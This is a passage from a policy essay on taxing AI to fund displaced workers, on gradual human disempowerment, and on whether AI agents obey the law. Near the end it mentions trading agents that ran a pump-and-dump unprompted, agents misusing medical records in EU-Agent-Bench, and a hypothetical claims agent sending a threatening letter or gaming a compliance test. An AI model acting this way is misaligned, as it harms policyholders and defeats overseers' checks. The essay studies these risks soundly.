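Under the Casar tax, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company pays the larger of two amounts each year. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed, and the second is 3% of what it received for AI services and certain dealings with related companies. Both rates rise if U-4, an unemployment rate that includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them, exceeds 5%.

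The insurer's agents cost $20 a claim, or $4 million for 200,000 claims a year. Suppose all of this goes to one AI company and the tokens would sell for $3 million on their own. The tax is $60,000 by the token calculation and $120,000 by the revenue calculation, and the company owes the larger amount. Even if it passes the whole tax on to the insurer, each claim costs only 60 cents more to settle, and automation still saves $99.40 a claim. A rate ten times as high would add $6 a claim.

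The token calculation produces the higher tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company receives. That could happen if the company gave its service away or sold it cheaply to win customers. Casar told DealBook, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the bill uses two measures so that companies can't avoid tax by changing the definition of a token.

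The tax would pay for a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care and housing, with good health cover and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. But $120,000 would fund only one and a half jobs at $80,000 each, while the insurer has eliminated 300. Across the whole industry, the tax would raise more for each job lost, because much of the AI use it covers displaces nobody. Every $100 billion of taxed revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for 37,500 such jobs before administrative costs. Whether that would be enough if displacement became severe depends on how quickly AI revenue and the tax rates grew.

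Unemployment is an imperfect trigger for the tax. A handler who takes a warehouse job at half her old pay is still employed, so her loss doesn't raise the unemployment rate. A graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring isn't counted either. And a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax. But Congress wouldn't have to decide which job losses AI caused, and the tax would bring in more money when more people need work.

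Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act relies partly on a 50% tax on excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. If the law treated a 10% return as normal, a company that invested $100 million and earned $30 million would have $20 million of excess profit and owe $10 million. In principle, such a tax does little to discourage investment, because a project that earns only a normal return owes nothing. Muresianu, who opposes special AI taxes, also wants the ordinary corporate tax to concentrate on "supernormal" profits. A normal return is hard to measure for a company whose main assets are ideas.

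Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, if unemployment reached 8.5%. The rate was 4.4% when Muresianu wrote. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, about 7 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 8.5%. Handlers who lost their jobs in an otherwise healthy economy would not get the 52 weeks, and graduates generally can't claim unemployment benefits without a work history.

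None of these bills is close to passing. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* was still with two House committees, according to Congress's official record. In Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC says he is "not hearing anything" about AI taxes from Republicans, who control Congress. Members of both parties have agreed more easily on training. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal for a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee a company retrains in AI-related skills.

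### Why New York dropped its displacement tax

Senator Michelle Hinchey told the National Law Review that she dropped the tax on replacing workers from her New York reporting bill because people kept asking where the money would go, and "we didn't have a clean enough answer". Oliver Roberts, a law school AI specialist who worked on the revision, thought removing the tax was essential because companies shouldn't be penalised for becoming more productive.

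In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, thinks legislators don't need to answer Hinchey's question first. Weinberg would put the revenue in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide how to use it once it was clearer who they were. This would avoid designing a programme for the wrong people, and Casar adds a political reason to act quickly, since AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections. But a legislature short of money would be tempted to raid a fund with no agreed purpose, and it can usually amend the law protecting it. The plan is also open to Gordon and Patel's legitimate complaint, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, that lawmakers have argued about which tax to use before deciding what they want it to achieve.

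A displacement tax also requires someone to decide which jobs AI eliminated, a problem Hinchey's answer doesn't address. Employers would have an even stronger reason to deny it than they do on a layoff notice, because admitting it would mean owing the tax. The tax law professor Xavier Oberson has a partial solution. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports that he would tax employers on an imputed salary, roughly what they would have paid people to do the robot's work. Switzerland taxes homeowners in a similar way, on the rent they would otherwise have paid. If the insurer's agents do the work of 300 people on $60,000, their imputed salary is $18 million, and a 7.65% tax on it recovers the $1.4 million in lost payroll tax. This works while handlers' pay is still known. It would be much harder to apply to a new insurer that had never employed handlers, or to work that no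 human has done for 20 years.

RAND's proposal would tax companies at a higher rate as their profit per worker rises, whatever the cause. In its example, a company with $1 million in profit and 100 employees makes $10,000 per worker. If it replaces 90 of them and makes the same total profit, its profit per worker rises to $100,000 and it enters a higher tax bracket.

Suppose the invented insurer makes $40 million with 800 staff, and $60 million with 500 staff after automating. Its profit per worker rises from $50,000 to $120,000. A 10% tax on profit above $50,000 per worker would cost it $3.5 million of the $20 million that automation saves. The insurer would still automate, but the public would get a share. The tax would be the same whether the insurer dismissed the handlers or simply stopped hiring, which is an advantage over every layoff-notice law. It would also work without a legal definition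 of AI.

Firms could avoid the extra tax by changing how many workers they have on paper. If the insurer bought a cleaning company with 2,000 staff and no profit, its profit per worker would fall to $24,000 and it would no longer owe the extra tax, though no handler would get a job back. Profitable businesses that never needed many workers would also pay more, even if they had automated nothing.

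### Avoidance and moving abroad

A tax on AI also needs a definition of what it taxes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Tokens seem easier to count because AI companies already bill for them, but the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues worry that a company could report the lowest count that fits its output, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model uses in reasoning that the customer never sees. They want cloud companies, which run the models on their hardware, to check the counts. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard rate for its type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model itself.

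They admit that the first two methods don't yet work reliably. But much of this may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the price, because the tax authority needs to know what customers paid, as it does for an ordinary sales tax, and can mostly ignore how many tokens they bought. Counting tokens matters more if the service is free, or if a vendor sells the insurer claims software with the AI included in the price.

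A fixed tax per token could far exceed the price of the token. In May 2026 Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed", according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs*. If the unit were a token and a model cost $10 per million tokens, a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 per million, a rate of 10,000%. The fraction would have to be tiny, and legislators would need to revise it whenever prices changed.

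Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a tax on computation falls by half if a model needs half the computing to produce the same text, while a token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed amount per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill. If competition leads providers to pass the saving on to customers, the price and the tax both fall by half.

A company can avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The Casar bill would tax a company that deploys such a model and uses it to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That would seem to cover the insurer even during a hiring freeze. But the insurer could say it installed the model to settle claims faster, which again raises the question of cause.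 Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find private deployments, which would be a large undertaking to collect a small tax.

Whether AI companies can avoid a tax by moving abroad depends on what a government taxes. Wyden has also drafted a plan to end early write-offs for data centres and tax their operators' receipts. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes Tax Foundation analysts who warn that the restrictions on write-offs could push data centres overseas. This objection is serious, because an Ohio insurer can use a model running in Canada almost as easily as one in Virginia. It is much weaker against a tax on sales to American users, which applies wherever the computers are. Irwin and colleagues favour taxing at the place of use partly for that reason, and partly because countries without AI companies could then collect some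 revenue. Small countries may not be free to adopt such a tax, since the United States threatened tariffs against European governments that taxed its digital companies.

Leddy also reports that analysts at Brookings and at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would rather reform capital taxes generally. The institute would tax large investment gains as they build up, or when the owner's heirs receive them, instead of letting them escape tax entirely. This would tax the fortunes people make from AI without requiring a definition of a token. Cato's warning that capital taxes reduce investment applies here too, but a tax on gains that have already made someone very rich seems less likely to stop an insurer from buying better software.

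### Owning a share

Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public part ownership of AI companies. The largest companies would have to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity, and smaller ones would have to do the same when they grew large enough. The bill's justification is that AI is a public resource that derives its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. Sanders' model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has over $89 billion in assets and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025.

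Paying even a modest $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion, so if it held a half stake in the companies, they would have to be worth $17 trillion. But the companies would be most valuable if AI did most of the work, which is when people would most need the income. Few other assets would insure workers so directly against losing their jobs to AI. However, investors who expect to lose half of a successful company may not fund the next one, or may fund it in another country.

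AI companies could also make a windfall commitment, a promise to give away a share of profits above some very high level, say 20% of anything over $500 billion a year. Signing costs a company almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, and one that later made $600 billion in a year would owe $20 billion. But it could avoid paying by spending more on research to keep its profits below the threshold, and a company that rich would be hard to beat in court. The promise also binds only the companies that make it. So far, AI company leaders have mostly expressed support for sharing. Osmonbekov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same as Casar's starting rate.

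A basic income would pay everyone a regular sum without conditions, so it would reach the graduates whom the insurer never hired, and nobody would need to prove that they had lost a job to AI. Casar told DealBook that he finds a small basic income for everyone "dystopic", because Americans want to work. Giving $12,000 a year to 260 million adults would cost about $3.1 trillion, more than half of current federal revenue, and would replace a fifth of a handler's wage. The extra $216 billion in Iselin and Nunn's rapid-growth projection comes to about $635 a person. A full basic income therefore looks affordable only if AI makes the economy much larger or taxes rise sharply, while Casar's jobs programme can start small and grow.

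Income also doesn't replace the influence claims handlers had over the instructions they carried out. A public job would give them colleagues and useful work, but no say in how insurers treat policyholders. Public ownership might do more if the shares carried votes. The managers of Sanders's fund could then press an AI company to change how its models behave, though someone would have to hold them accountable to the public. The managers would still have no vote at the insurer, whose executives would continue to write the instructions its claims agents follow.

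## Why law may fail to keep people influential

A tax on AI, a layoff notice requirement or a right to a human reviewer helps people only if a legislature passes it, officials enforce it, and both resist industry requests to repeal it. Advocates of new law mostly assume that governments will do this, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may stop. It says that governments and companies serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

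Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Research on catastrophic risks from AI has mostly dealt with people who misuse a powerful system or with systems that seize control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks.

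### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think modern economies and states are fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also can't run without human labour and thought, which limits how badly those in charge can treat the people who supply it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

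Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because they have money to buy it, mainly from working. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance with the law. Like Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed, Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence made governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. They argue that even autocracies had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

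If AI does the work, institutions depend less on people. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. And because the economy, culture and the state affect each other, people who lose influence in one find it harder to keep it in the others.

In a mild outcome, people would be richer than today but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worst, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. His estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model.

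### From an automated claims department to a changed statute

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss the legal system when they write about the state, but otherwise say only that someone could make a similar argument about law. The insurer that replaced 300 claims handlers shows how such an argument might go.

A handler on $60,000 generates about $14,000 a year in federal income and payroll tax, so the 300 together generate $4.2 million. If the insurer keeps the $20 million a year that automation saves, it owes 21% of that in corporate tax, which is also $4.2 million. Federal revenue stays the same even if none of the handlers finds another job. But the money used to come from 300 people who had to be healthy, educated and willing to work, and now it comes from one company's profits. A legislator who wants to protect the revenue has less reason to worry about the handlers and more reason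 to please the insurer.

Replacing people with AI also removes those who could refuse. Handlers could object to an unfair instruction, and so could the officials and police officers who carry out a government's orders. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of refusal an important limit even on dictators, who need someone to staff the security forces.

Companies can also spend what they save through automation on political influence. If the insurer spends 1% of its savings on lobbying, that is $200,000 a year. To match it, the former handlers would each have to give $667 a year after losing their salaries. The insurer might ask for a shorter notice period, then for permission to let software refuse claims without review. If it succeeds, the next round of automation is cheaper and yields more money for lobbying. The insurer can do all this without bribing an official or breaking a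 campaign finance rule. An AI system might also find strategies that no lobbyist would think of. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's financial data and laws with the goal of "maximum profit legally", and expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice.

Taxing the insurer and paying the handlers an income would help them, but Kulveit and colleagues think it shifts the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. When the government instead hands out wealth produced by AI, citizens depend on it, and it can threaten to reduce their payments. So this remedy for lost economic power works only if people keep their political power, which is also at risk.

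The handlers can still vote, and there are far more displaced workers than insurers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but they worry that politicians will rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says, while automated police make protest less effective. Losing their jobs doesn't by itself make the handlers' votes worthless, so these worries depend on further assumptions about how people will use AI.

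### Do votes need economic power behind them?

Retired people are a counterexample to the idea that influence depends on work. In the United States they receive public pensions and health care, vote at much higher rates than young adults, and punish politicians who threaten their benefits. Few groups do better in politics, even though most retirees no longer have labor to withhold.

However, retired people live in a society where most other adults work. Younger workers pay for their benefits, and accept this partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many people also feel that pensioners earned their benefits through 40 years of contributions. A graduate whom the insurer never hired has made no such contributions, and the owners of AI companies don't expect to become unemployed graduates. The example therefore shows that a group can keep its influence without working,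 but not that a whole population could.

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani for the view that such states can more easily ignore their people. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and a ruler can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

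The Gulf monarchies fit this description, with a lot of oil, little or no income tax and weak parliaments. But they had ruling families before they had oil wealth, so the comparison can't show that oil kept democracy away. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and has remained one. Following a single country over time is fairer than comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia, but it can also mislead, because an insecure ruler may pump more oil to pay for support. The oil income would then be a result of weak accountability rather than its cause.

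Norway also offers only limited reassurance. It taxes wages heavily and needs its people to work, so its politicians have never been able to do without them. It shows at most that a strong democracy can survive receiving a large income from something other than labour. If the order of events matters, countries that build strong institutions before AI replaces most workers will be in a much better position than those that try to build them afterwards.

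The Gulf also shows that people can be needed and still have little influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they have almost no say in government, because the authorities can deport anyone who organises a strike and recruit someone else. Slave owners in the American South likewise depended completely on people who had no say in government. Labour seems to give people influence only when they can safely withhold it, which usually takes legal rights. This complicates the argument, because some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues credit to economic need came from law. But it also suggests that legal rights and economic need have helped to sustain each other, and nobody knows how well the rights would last if people were no longer needed.

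### AI that writes and enforces law

People could also lose influence over law more directly if AI takes over making it. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt cites this law along with larger plans to use AI in similar ways. The United Arab Emirates indicated in 2025 that it would use AI to write national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Some federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions, and not all of them did so openly.

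These examples are modest. The chatbot's text in Porto Alegre was about water meters, and AI might well write clearer and more consistent laws than tired legislators do. But whoever writes the first draft has influence even if someone else votes on it. Suppose a state asks an AI model to update the rule that insurers must investigate claims reasonably, and the model adds the words "including by automated means" on page 60. A legislator who reads only a two-page summary may never learn that she voted to make human investigation optional.

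Different drafters usually make different mistakes, which makes the mistakes easier to catch, but this protection is weaker with AI. Kolt expects a small number of underlying models to support most legal AI agents, because the best models are much better than the rest. A legislature, a court and a regulator could then all rely on the same model and share its biases. If the model misreads a clause when drafting, it may misread it in the same way when helping a judge interpret it, and the judge may then miss the error.

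Kolt also worries about laws that people can no longer follow. AI could revise rules faster than anyone can learn them, or justify them by reasoning that humans don't understand. It could set standards of care that only machines can meet. If a regulation required an insurer to compare every new claim with 10,000 earlier ones within a minute, the insurer could comply only by automating, so the regulation would in effect ban human handlers.

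Governments could use AI agents to enforce laws against tax evasion, benefit fraud or traffic offences, initially by detecting violations, and may later let the agents decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Officials already have a lot of power when they make these choices, and whoever controlled the agents would have even more. An AI company might have its agents overlook offences that help its business, and an authoritarian government could use agents to find and punish critics. Someone who wanted to challenge an unjust law in court might be penalised before a judge had heard the argument.

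### Obeying a law that AI helped to write

Designing AI systems to obey the law makes sense if the law comes from a source other than AI. Kolt compares the idea to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's "law taming code", the use of law to make software easier to control. If AI writes both the law and the code, the approach becomes what Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular".

AI has already begun, in a small way, to help write its own code and rules. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said in December 2025 that the agent had written all of his contributions to Claude Code during the previous 30 days. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists several Claude models among its authors and says they often wrote the first draft. The constitution is a company document, not a law, and Anthropic's employees could reject anything the models wrote. Kolt uses the constitution to show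 that AI can gain a role in writing its own rules without scheming, because people may invite it to.

Testing whether AI obeys the law may not protect people if AI also drafts the law. Suppose a regulator's AI model drafts a rule saying that an insurer has "considered" a complaint once its system has produced a reply. The insurer's agent, built on the same model, then replies to every complaint within a second and gets a perfect score on a test of whether it obeys the law. Yet policyholders are worse off than under the old rule, which required somebody to look at the complaint, even though the agent might have broken that rule 200 times a year. Testing the agent more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because the problem is in the rule.

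This circularity is a matter of degree, though. AI drafting is no more circular than asking a clerk to write the rule if people decide what the rule should achieve, compare the draft with that aim and can repeal it when policyholders complain. It becomes circular when the people who check the draft depend on AI to tell them what it means, whether the rule worked and what voters think of it. Kolt doesn't say how close any government is to that point, and the known examples seem far from it.

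Supporters of AI rights propose accepting that humans and AI will shape law together and giving AI agents a formal place in the legal system. Kolt warns that this could backfire. Legal personhood allowed powerful companies to influence the rules that bind them, and AI agents with broad rights might do the same. He wants researchers on legal alignment to study how to protect people's ability to take part in the legal system, as well as how to make AI obey the law.

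### Are human institutions worth protecting as they are?

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) extends the worry from lawmaking to the rule of law, universities and the press. Hartzog and Silbey argue that such institutions depend on people who learn from each other, disagree and explain their decisions. They argue that AI weakens all of this by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short and isolating people. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey expect the harm to come, in most cases, from AI that works as intended. A court could therefore lose its value as an institution even if its AI system never made a legal error.

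Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", but they still see a use for law. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes their closing warning that institutions will dissolve "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread". In this respect they are more hopeful about law than Kulveit and colleagues, although the legislature has to pass those rules before it decays too.

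Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that whether AI destroys institutions depends on what it is "compared to," and that Hartzog and Silbey compare it with institutions as they are supposed to work. According to Paul Horwitz's review of both papers for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss new work they like, Perlman points out that many people can't get a lawyer and have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

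Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims. Ten policyholders hire lawyers and eight of them win, while the other 90 give up. With an AI legal assistant, 60 of the 90 sue and half win, adding 30 successful cases. Even if the ten used the assistant instead of lawyers and only five of them won, 35 people would get their money instead of eight. Comparing the assistant only with a competent lawyer would make AI look harmful, because the success rate among people who sue falls from 80% to 50%.

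This is a good reply about the near future, but it doesn't address what may happen to courts over a generation. If junior lawyers no longer prepare cases, fewer people will know enough to become good judges, and the loss would not show up in the count of successful claims for years. Horwitz sees the disagreement as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and the precautionary approach people take to catastrophic and irreversible threats. He also doubts that AI started the decline, since trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were falling long before. If he is right, banning AI in courts would not restore that trust and commitment, though it might keep AI from speeding up the decline.

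### Would people let it happen?

Critics of gradual disempowerment often object that it portrays people as strangely passive. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs can organise, strike, vote for new parties or break machines. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

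Jedlička acknowledges that those revolts mostly failed to stop the machines. But he thinks today's displaced workers may be better at organising because many are skilled professionals. Hollywood writers have already used a strike to demand limits on AI. He also expects results to vary by place. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party closely controls China's economy, so neither has to follow the American path.

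Jedlička thinks whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI really caused it. If so, employers gain little politically by leaving AI out of a layoff notice when voters already assume it was the reason. Public anger could grow even if AI displaced workers slowly, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. People who believed a prediction of disempowerment could then act early enough to keep it from coming true.

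Kulveit and colleagues wrote before Jedlička, but their argument suggests a reply to him about timing. A general strike works only while the economy still needs workers, just as a strike at the insurer works only while it still needs handlers. Protest also depends on police who hesitate to use force, and AI could replace some of them. So resistance is likely to be strongest early, when the losses look small, and to weaken as they become visible to nearly everyone. Jedlička partly supports this when he concedes that an uprising might fail and strengthen those in power for decades, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before anyone revolted.

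The two views are therefore closer than they first appear. Jedlička argues persuasively that the process won't be smooth, and Kulveit and colleagues treat resistance too briefly. But while conflict makes the future harder to predict, it doesn't make it good for workers. Some people will also depend on AI companies for their jobs, investments or public payments, and Jedlička expects these "AI-loyalists" to defend the industry against its opponents. A government that pays every citizen a dividend from AI profits might create millions of such loyalists.

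### The law's record with corporations

People still have political influence after centuries of living with corporations, and supporters of legal alignment see this as a reason for optimism. Kolt more cautiously calls the law's record "mixed".

Law can act too late to prevent serious harm, as it did with tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Governments eventually contained it by taxing cigarettes heavily, banning smoking in many workplaces and making the companies pay large settlements, but millions of people died before they did. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Dominic Leggett's argument that, where regulation is weak, corporate law can oblige companies to harm people if this benefits shareholders.

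Doctors, journalists, scientists, jurors and former employees who released documents helped correct the tobacco industry. Automation removes many of the employees who could release such documents. It could also weaken pressure from customers, because public anger would do little harm to an industry that sold mainly to other automated businesses.

### What legislators did in 2025 and 2026

The US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, and California passed laws on automated firing and layoff notices. This suggests that AI money did not yet control lawmaking and that elected officials still saw a reason to respond to workers.

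But they also removed many of the parts that would have cost employers most, such as the California bill's right to bid first on other jobs and the New York bill's tax on replacing workers. New York public employees with collective agreements got the strongest protection, while graduates who haven't been hired yet got almost none.

This pattern fits the idea that people get legal protection when they already have bargaining power, but it doesn't show that AI is taking that power away. Business lobbyists weakened labour bills long before chatbots existed, and some legislators sincerely doubted that the proposals would work. Labour still receives most of the national income, so the process Kulveit and colleagues describe has not gone far enough for its political effects to be visible. These two years are more useful as a baseline. If a similar bill came up in 2036, after AI had replaced a large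 part of the workforce, we could check whether legislators cut it back further.

If AI spreads as slowly as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, there should be several such chances to compare and correct course. If it spreads quickly, there might be only one or two.

### Safeguards that might hold

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay people and support human work. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by avoiding it, and a country that keeps strict rules may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from losing influence altogether.

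Keeping humans in control of lawmaking is probably the easiest safeguard, but requiring a human vote isn't enough. If a legislature considers 10 bills a day and AI drafting raises this to 100, members working an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each. They would formally control every law but understand very few. Limiting the number and length of bills would do more to preserve control than adding another vote. So would the rule Kulveit and colleagues favour, that AI-written material must be understandable to people. Legislators could also have human staff draft the most important provisions, or compare drafts from different models, although comparing drafts helps less if the models share flaws.

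Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence with faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate could read 100 bills a day and warn a former claims handler about the one that affects her. This seems useful, and no one would have to give up the benefits of AI. But if the same few companies supply the delegates and lobby for the bills, she has reason to doubt that her delegate fully represents her interests.

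Public ownership of AI companies could give people an income that doesn't depend on wages, but a fixed number of shares may not preserve their influence. Suppose a public fund owns 20% of a company, which then issues 10% more shares each year to raise money. If the fund pays all its income to citizens and buys no new shares, it will own only about 7.7% after ten years. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's cautionary example of England's landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs as new industries grew. Public ownership would better preserve people's influence if the law entitled the fund to a fixed percentage of each company, including new ones, and gave it voting rights.

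A legislature could still abolish the fund or the limits on AI drafting, though putting them in a constitution would make that harder. Amending the US Constitution requires approval by three-quarters of the states, so an industry that won over Congress for a year could not repeal such a rule. However, the same requirement makes the rule hard to adopt, and people might later regret a detailed provision written before they understood AI. A short guarantee, such as a right to a human judge, is safer to entrench than a tax rate.

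A constitution works only if people enforce it. Judges have to rule against the government, and officials have to obey those rulings even when the government doesn't want them to. People in courts, tax offices and the police can refuse an order to ignore the constitution. Keeping them in these jobs when AI could do the work is expensive, and a government that wants more control will be the most eager to remove them. AI agents designed to refuse unlawful orders could take over part of this role, but only if the government couldn't quietly replace them with agents that don't refuse.

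These measures are easier to adopt while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička points out that early choices about a technology can become very hard to reverse, even when they have little to do with its quality. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a costly dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later railway builders had to accept the result. Early rules on AI could also last, and they could either protect people or lock in whatever suits today's strongest companies.

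### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep political influence after they lose their economic role. Researchers could measure changes in both people's economic role and their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex legislation becomes, how much courts and officials rely on AI, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

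The theory can be tested by looking at how these figures move together. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40% in some countries and stays the same in others. If governments in the first group become less likely to pass and enforce laws that most voters want, that will strongly support Kulveit and colleagues. Their theory will look much weaker if voters there still get laws that cost AI companies a lot of money. The test has to include enforcement because a government that has stopped listening to people may still pass popular laws without enforcing them.

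Researchers would need to rule out other explanations, such as a recession or a weak opposition party, and a handful of countries may be too few for that. Political scientists could run smaller tests sooner in towns and regions that depend heavily on office work that AI may automate first. They could check whether representatives from those places become less responsive as local jobs disappear. But a region's unemployed can still rely on voters and taxpayers elsewhere, so a reassuring result would have the same weakness as the example of retired people.

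If Kulveit and colleagues are right, clear proof that voters have lost influence would also come too late for them to do much about it. This mainly supports measures that would be worth having even if the theory is wrong, such as readable laws, courts that give human reasons and reliable figures on who makes decisions. It doesn't justify every precaution, since a rule that stopped insurers from using AI would cost policyholders money every year for a benefit that might never come.

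## Do AI agents obey the law when tested and when deployed?

AI agents could take over the role of employees and officials who used to refuse unlawful orders, but only if the agents refuse them too. An agent has to know the law, notice that the law applies to its next action, and comply even when that gets in the way of its goal. The insurer's claims agent might answer an exam question about extortion correctly but not recognise its own letter to a policyholder as a threat. Or it might recognise the threat and send the letter anyway, because a manager told it to settle disputes faster.

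Suppose an agent knows the relevant rule in 98% of cases, recognizes that it applies in 90% of those, and follows it in 80% of those. The agent then obeys the law about 71% of the time. Perfect legal knowledge would raise that only to 72%. Exam results mainly measure legal knowledge, so they may be the least important evidence even though they are the most encouraging.

### Exams and benchmarks

Models' legal knowledge has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading set of legal tasks for AI. This fits the improvement in law school grades described earlier, and newer models probably do even better.

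Scores like these can mislead if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data or don't resemble real cases. Most tests also cover particular jurisdictions, so a high score on federal law is little evidence of how a model would do on Ohio's claims-handling rules. There is often no reliable answer key, because even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of published opinions.

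The most useful legal skill for a law-following agent is probably predicting whether a court would find a planned action illegal. The agent should also be able to explain the prediction, since a manager whose instruction it refuses will want to know why. Some researchers are trying to combine language models with argument graphs, which set out each step of a legal argument so that a person can check it.

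Besides the jury study described earlier, O'Keefe and colleagues report other comparisons of how models and people judge what is reasonable. These found many similarities but also differences, some of which depended on the model. Two insurers using different software could therefore apply different standards of care to the same burst pipe. In these studies, the model also judges somebody else's conduct and has nothing to gain from a lenient answer.

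### Tests of what agents do

Earlier experiments, such as the one in which trading agents developed a pump-and-dump scheme, showed that agents can break the law without being asked. Newer benchmarks are meant to measure how readily agents do this in ordinary work.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests and a limited set of software tools, then checks whether they use the tools in ways that break EU law. For example, an insurance employee might ask for a list of customers likely to renew, which an agent could produce with or without searching their medical records. The paper found that larger models didn't obey the law more reliably, whereas models' exam results have risen steadily. It concluded that current training methods don't yet make agents legally reliable.

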